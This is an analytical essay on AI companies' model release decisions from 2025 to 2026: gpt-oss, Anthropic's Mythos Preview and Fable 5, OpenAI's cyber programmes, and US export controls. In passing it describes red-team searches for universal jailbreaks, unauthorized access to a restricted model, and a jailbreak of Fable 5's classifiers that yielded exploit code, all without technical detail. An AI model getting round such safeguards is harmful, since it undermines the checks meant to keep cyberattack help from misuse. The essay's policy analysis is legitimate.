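DeepSeek's success best explains the timing. OpenAI had kept the weights of its main language models private since 2020, and Altman criticised that policy within two weeks of R1's release. His prediction that OpenAI would have a smaller lead is more credible because it is unflattering to the company. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, doubted that the new model was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. But he said in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) that OpenAI would lose "influence,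 goodwill, and community innovation" if it ignored developers who use open models. That is also a competitive motive, and OpenAI's rivals included Meta as well as DeepSeek. On the day of the announcement, Altman mocked the licence for Meta's Llama models, promising not to do anything "silly" such as barring services with more than 700 million monthly users. OpenAI released its model under the Apache licence, which has no such restriction.

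Like Google when it released Gemma, OpenAI was among the leaders in paid models but had no recent open models.

Customer demand was one reason for the change, and it had been growing before DeepSeek became famous. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep "full data control". A factory, for example, may need AI in machines with no internet connection. OpenAI could not sell API access to such customers, so it lost no sales by giving them a model. Curran thought an open model could also help OpenAI sell to large companies that want some work done in the cloud and some on their own machines. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to work with the same programming interface as its paid models, so customers can more easily use both.

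Customer demand fits the kind of models OpenAI released well, but it does not alone explain why the company acted in spring 2025. In 2020 OpenAI had argued that its models were too large for most organisations to run, and in 2025 it built two that were small enough. But many businesses had wanted local models before 2025 and were already using Llama and Mistral models.

US policy influenced how OpenAI presented the release more than the decision itself. On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that "democratic AI" needed a balance between open and closed models to prevail over China's AI. In August OpenAI said that open models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models, appeared in July 2025, almost four months after OpenAI promised the release.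 The plan therefore could not have caused that promise, though it could have made OpenAI more confident about releasing the model.

Lehane's post also said that closed models protected America's strategic advantage, which was in tension with releasing open ones. According to Goldman, OpenAI had previously cited the risk of Chinese firms using its technology as a reason not to release open models. That risk remained, and Rao thought the company was "talking out of both sides".

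Critics had also mocked OpenAI's name for years. In February 2025 Elon Musk led a $97 billion bid for the company and said it was time for OpenAI to return to being "open source", according to ITPro's *Sam Altman thinks OpenAI has been on the 'wrong side of history'*. OpenAI's board rejected the bid. Releasing an open model helped the company answer Musk, who was also suing it. But Altman had made his "wrong side of history" remark before the bid, and similar criticism after GPT-3 and GPT-4 had not changed OpenAI's policy. The criticism probably made the release more attractive but was not the main reason for it.

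Safety concerns affected when and in what form OpenAI released a model, though they do not explain why it wanted to release one. The company tested for misuse that would have been easier to ignore, and it delayed a launch it had already announced.

### A reversal or a second product line?

With gpt-oss, OpenAI published language model weights for the first time since GPT-2, though it had published other kinds of model in between, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. It still withheld the weights of its best models. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, which Björkegren classes as closed. OpenAI wrote that open models "complement our hosted models" and advised customers who needed images or built-in tools to keep using its API.

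Revenue and competition explain OpenAI's decision to keep o4-mini's weights private better than safety does. The model was about as capable as gpt-oss-120b, so once gpt-oss was public, releasing o4-mini's text abilities would have added little risk. Weil had suggested opening an older model, but OpenAI trained a new one instead, which avoided revealing the design of a product it was selling.

OpenAI accepted some competition with its own paid models. Goldman had written that the company couldn't release an open model that competed with them, but any cloud company could host gpt-oss-120b and offer reasoning close to o4-mini's. OpenAI had better models to sell, which limited the loss.

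Later releases also fit the idea of a second product line. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from the original two to classify harmful content according to a written policy. These helped other companies moderate their services and did not compete with ChatGPT. In August 2026, according to *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its own new chip. The model was a sensible choice because it was familiar, but it was a year old by then.

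OpenAI's open models had fallen behind by October 2026, when Nathan Lambert estimated that more than twenty Chinese open models were ahead of all of them. OpenAI offered the main models it launched that autumn, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, only through its own services and those of its partners. The disagreement Altman had mentioned in 2025 also seems to have continued, judging by the July 2026 post in which OpenAI's Dean Ball warned against a world dominated by open weights.

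By then OpenAI also had stronger safety grounds for keeping its best model closed. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had released gpt-oss because it stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning, whereas Astra was above High without it.

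## Models withheld on security grounds, 2022 to 2026

A developer that keeps a model's weights private usually still sells access to the model, as OpenAI has done since GPT-3. Anthropic has twice kept a working model from paying customers too, holding back the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 2026 OpenAI also began to limit some cybersecurity models to users it had approved.

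### The first Claude

Former OpenAI staff, including people who had led the work on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Unlike OpenAI, the company kept its models closed from the start. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) says that it publishes safety research but generally not research that makes AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. This stated reason, like OpenAI's worry about a race when it launched GPT-4, could justify withholding almost any technique, and the policy also protects Anthropic's business.

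Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March. In a February 2026 podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had feared starting an "arms race" that would leave too little time for safety work. He called the decision not to release Claude earlier "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

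Amodei gave this account almost four years later, when a reputation for restraint was valuable to his company. But Anthropic had described the main facts in March 2023, the month it released Claude. It wrote that it had put safety research ahead of release and was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

That condition follows the logic of marginal risk, since releasing Claude would do less to start a race once ChatGPT was public. It also meant that Anthropic would hold back only until a less cautious rival acted. OpenAI started the race anyway within months, and Anthropic lost its chance to launch first. Anthropic also could not easily stay out of the market, because it believed serious safety research needs the largest models, which are expensive to train. Competition therefore ended the delay, as it had ended Google's delay in releasing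 Bard.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

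The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

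Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Under this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, these organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

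Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer equally capable models to everyone, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a weaker model. It did not say how well they had to perform in tests, and it would decide for itself when they were ready. It suggested that an independent body might later take over large security projects of this kind.

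A handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic still controlled the weights, unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, so it could cut off any intruder it identified.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's public statements about its safeguards changed quickly:

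- On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such models (Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post, 2026).
- On 28 May it reported "swift progress" and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).
- On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), it extended access to about 150 more organisations and wrote that it had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards.
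- On 9 June it called its safeguards robust enough and released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners the same day. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 has no such block on cybersecurity work. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity block.

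Anthropic based its case for release mainly on attempts to defeat the classifiers. It paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, but hoped to make attacks slow and costly enough to catch. To help catch them, it began keeping all customers' traffic with these models for 30 days.

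These tests are better evidence than Anthropic's assurances alone, but they do not explain the change between 2 and 9 June. Final results may have arrived that week. If not, Anthropic was too pessimistic on 2 June or too confident on 9 June. It also had commercial reasons to hurry. OpenAI had been selling its latest model, GPT-5.5, since April. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that, just over a week before the launch, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares.

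Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted less precise classifiers for the sake of speed. It set them to block more than necessary, so Opus 4.8 would answer most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones. Anthropic said the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but biologists would see this far more often than novelists.

Anthropic has kept this division, except for a suspension after a US government order in June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). In September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). In October it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

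### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Its models refused fewer requests for help with security work from people who verified their identity, and a few organisations got more permissive models. OpenAI also offered $10 million in free use to teams with a record of fixing flaws.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. It first offered this version to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI did the same with its next model, releasing GPT-5.5 generally in April and a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, 2026) to a limited group in May.

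| Model | Launch in 2026 | Who could use it | Cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | Allowed for defensive work |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Security companies, organisations and researchers vetted by OpenAI | Fewer refusals than GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Any customer | A weaker model answers |
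| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Organisations with access to Mythos Preview | Block removed |

OpenAI presented its policy as more democratic. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), it wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria such as identity checks. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic had admitted. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reflects a similar worry that a few companies will control the strongest models.

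The companies' models also differed. OpenAI judged its ordinary safeguards good enough for GPT-5.4, so it sold the main model to everyone and restricted only the permissive version. In April, Anthropic restricted its main model. OpenAI had less reason for caution, because GPT-5.4 had done worse than Opus 4.6 in the AI Security Institute's 32-step exercise. After Anthropic released Fable 5, its approach was much the same as OpenAI's.

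### Commercial explanations

Several critics thought Anthropic had business reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. In an April memo to investors, seen by Bloomberg and reported by The Edge Singapore, OpenAI cited the analyst Ben Thompson and suggested that one reason might be a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic could not have served many more customers, it lost few sales by withholding the model, and its decision would be weaker evidence of its concern for safety.

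Anthropic had struggled to keep its services online that spring, while OpenAI was advertising its larger supply of computing power. In June Anthropic admitted that its capacity was still limited. It included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would pay by usage until Anthropic had more computing power. The same launch also weakens the shortage theory, because Anthropic released a model during a shortage by charging for usage and could have tried this in April. However, Fable 5 was priced 60 percent below Mythos Preview. If it was also cheaper to run, the shortage may have been a bigger obstacle in April than in June.

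Sam Altman called Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering them a bomb shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The comparison is unfair on one point, since the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was free use that it gave to participants. Altman was also a competitor who had just launched a restricted model of his own. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist with no such interest, also called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*.

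The danger could be real even though Anthropic surely benefited from the attention. Independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson also accepted that the cautious rollout was justified, but he had more doubts about the public release because users can find ways around safeguards.

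*Anthropic Limits Mythos AI Model Release* raises another possible explanation, that Anthropic wanted to reserve its best model for large companies. Several of its partners were large companies, and the free period gave them time to become dependent on the model before they had to pay. But if Anthropic had planned to charge a few rich customers a high price, it gave up the plan after nine weeks, when it cut the price and started selling to everyone.

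A company that sells only to a short list of known customers can more easily prevent distillation, in which rivals train models on its outputs. Anthropic did not give this as a reason in April, but it made distillation one of the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers block. It argued that a competitor could copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards. That danger is real, but blocking distillation would also protect Anthropic's sales from harmless copies.

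Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models, saying it was worried that recent models could speed up AI development. Willison pointed out that the 319-page system card disclosed that users would not see when these limits applied. Fortune (2026) reported that, after researchers protested, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Limits that apply to outsiders but not to Anthropic's own staff would widen its lead, even if they also slowed the field.

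In July, after some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models, Amodei responded to the general charge that the company was protecting its business. In a post published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never asked for a ban and that shielding American companies from competition "has never been my goal". He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and said that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety tests. By that reasoning, Anthropic could publish the weights of an early Claude model, since people can already download much better ones. Safety is a poor explanation for why it has not. Like OpenAI with o4-mini, Anthropic may not want to reveal how it designs its products.

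### Was it GPT-2 again?

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, and found elements of a publicity stunt as well as possible grounds for caution. The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026. OpenAI gathered most of its evidence after announcing its decision. Anthropic published a 244-page model card on the day of its announcement, a government institute tested the model, and software makers confirmed many of the reported software flaws by fixing them.

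Some of Anthropic's figures were still too high. By 22 May, reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software and rated as serious. They found that 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. The security company VulnCheck examined some of the findings and listed one confirmed vulnerability, three false alarms and an ordinary bug.

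Schneier rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic acknowledged that models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws. But Mythos Preview had a clear lead in the British test, which measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack. Schneier could therefore be right about finding flaws without undermining Anthropic's main reason for the restriction.

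Anthropic's lead was probably no longer than the four to seven months that Shevlane estimated OpenAI had gained with GPT-2. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A newer version of Mythos Preview was still ahead of GPT-5.5 in British tests in May (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). By late July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the best American models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). That comparison was about general ability, so Anthropic's models may have kept a longer lead in cyberattack ability.

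The two companies also ended their restrictions for different reasons. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after others had published similar models, so it could argue that it was adding little risk. Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as the world's strongest model for cybersecurity when it released Fable 5, so it could not make the same argument and relied on its classifiers instead. OpenAI could not have relied on classifiers in 2019 because it was giving away the weights.

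Defenders made far more use of the delay in 2026 than in 2019, when OpenAI's research partners mostly studied the danger. Glasswing's participants found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software by late May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*.

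Volunteers who maintain open-source software benefited less. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Schneier thought the small number of fixes was suspicious. Anthropic had already addressed such doubts, noting that it had reported many of the flaws only recently, that some fixes appear without an announcement, and that maintainers were overwhelmed. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

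People who find a software flaw customarily wait about 90 days before publishing the details, so that the software's owner can fix it. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, when many of the flaws were probably still unfixed.

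## Government pressure to restrict and to open models, 2023 to 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreigners from using it. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Since 2023 the government had relied mainly on voluntary promises, studies and encouragement, and it had dropped its one binding rule on model weights before companies had to comply.

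### US policy on model weights, 2023 to 2025

The seven companies that promised safety reports to the White House in July 2023 also promised to protect their unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff. They agreed that a company should release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. The promise covered theft and leaks, so companies could still publish weights on purpose. Meta signed three days after releasing Llama 2 and continued to publish Llama models until 2025. OpenAI had kept its main models' weights private since 2020, so the promise did not require it to change its release policy either.

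In October 2023 President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, invited comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. NTIA assessed how much risk open weights add compared with closed models and existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out later restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and prepare to act if a model crossed one. The report made Meta's open-weight policy safer from restriction but did not prompt it, since Meta had released Llama 3.1 a week earlier.

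A week before Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, a little over a third of that. The rule exempted published weights, so a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the rule is unlikely to have changed any developer's release policy.

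In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models but left each release decision to the developer. The plan called for measures to support them, including easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities. It argued that American open models could become world standards in business and research. It did not pay companies to publish weights or penalise those that kept them private.

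### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The government became more involved after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The White House prepared an order on testing advanced models and invited AI executives to Washington, then abruptly postponed the order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Officials disagreed about how strict and how mandatory the testing should be.

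President Donald Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests of hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Developers that took part could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, 2026).

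The order also provided that this section did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to require a licence for two models already on the market.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign persons abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

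Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5. It later identified the source as a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

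Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the report showed only routine defensive work. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

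Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the comparison was right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because a foreigner who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from a Chinese model that the directive did not cover. The jailbreak also does not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which had no block on cybersecurity work to get around. Only vetted partners could use that model, though some of them were foreign.

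A senior official gave FOX Business a second reason for the directive, Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Other sources told the broadcaster the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic said officials had asked the company, without explaining the problem, to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. All the sources were anonymous, and each side had a reputation to protect. If the official's account is accurate, the directive was partly a punishment for not cooperating, so it is weaker evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous.

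Anthropic complied but objected to the decision and the process. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying a standard of recalling models over one such weakness to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear, public rules and a technical basis.

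### Was using Fable 5 an export?

Commerce sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on items that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. To justify the directive on these grounds, Commerce would have to defend three steps, and lawyers questioned all of them:

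1. **The model is a controlled technology.** The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name the item. Commerce had also never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
2. **Letting a foreigner use the model exports it.** In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, without ever seeing the weights.
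3. **The military-intelligence risk justifies a worldwide rule.** The regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners from everywhere, whatever they used the model for.

Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access to a model into an export. Commerce might defend the second step by saying that a foreign laboratory with access could distil the model, which might eventually transfer the technology. But the regulations don't apply that reasoning to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, while giving them the compiled program does not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover much of the source code from it.

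Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The controls ended a week later, before the legal dispute was resolved.

The legal doubts made little immediate difference, because Anthropic ran the models on its own service and could switch them off that evening. If customers had been running downloaded copies, neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched them off. The directive therefore gave foreign businesses, and American businesses with foreign staff, a practical reason to prefer open weights.

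### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies were allowed to use the model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The company admitted that it would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It made four commitments to the government:

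- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before a wide release;
- to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share its reports on threats before publishing them;
- to assign staff and computing power to joint security research;
- to work with officials and other developers on a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

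Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals, and that it had been testing models with government partners for nearly two years. It did not say which commitments, if any, Commerce had demanded in return for lifting the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners.

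Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure. A shared scale might have helped both sides in June, when they argued about severity without an agreed definition.

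### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve it.

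OpenAI agreed to stagger the release, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 organisations. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company told the government about the partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a stronger government role, saying that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems, but it called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

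OpenAI's tests gave officials some reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as many output tokens. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the level that its later model Astra reached. The company already planned a phased release because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, but it said it was starting with such a small group at the government's request.

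OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Between those dates, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

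The denial is accurate about the executive order but doesn't fit well with what Lutnick had written a week earlier, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI had just seen the same department take a competitor's main product off the market with one letter. It could legally have refused the White House's request, but that would have risked a longer delay and worse relations with a government whose goodwill it needed. The source who described the request also said OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the directive to Anthropic. OpenAI might therefore have agreed to some limits anyway, but the directive made refusal look riskier.

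### The debate over Chinese open models

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and the administration's attention moved from American closed models to Chinese open ones. Officials had discussed measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence;
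- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach;
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models;
- applying rules meant to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared slowing innovation stopped all of these, even as the administration publicly praised open models in its Action Plan. Some of those officials had left by summer 2026, and K3 revived the idea. An interagency panel had also approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

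The administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation is useful for making smaller models but covert copying on an industrial scale is unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such cases. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that Kratsios's distinction would let the government punish a Chinese company without restricting open weights in general.

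The safety case for banning American companies from using K3 was weaker than the talk of security suggested. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes reported that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. A ban would also not have stopped criminals or foreign governments from downloading it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI disputed this and said that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI wanted a national system for evaluating new models quickly.

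### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and groups published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, so reports from the following Monday name Anthropic as the only major company that had not signed. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison (2026).

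The letter argued that open models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. According to the text published by Microsoft, its signatories preferred targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying over broad limits on distillation. Many of them had a commercial interest in this position. Nvidia sells chips that models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. Signing the letter didn't commit a company to release anything. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Google and OpenAI still depended on the same closed business model as Anthropic.

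In his response on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied ever seeking a ban. His greater worry was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that it didn't matter whether such a government published its models, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model made for its army. His second worry was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious faults of their own. Open models might add to this danger because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he said a ban on use by American businesses would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

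Anthropic supported three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei thought that testing would have to include China to be effective, and that China might agree because it also had reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

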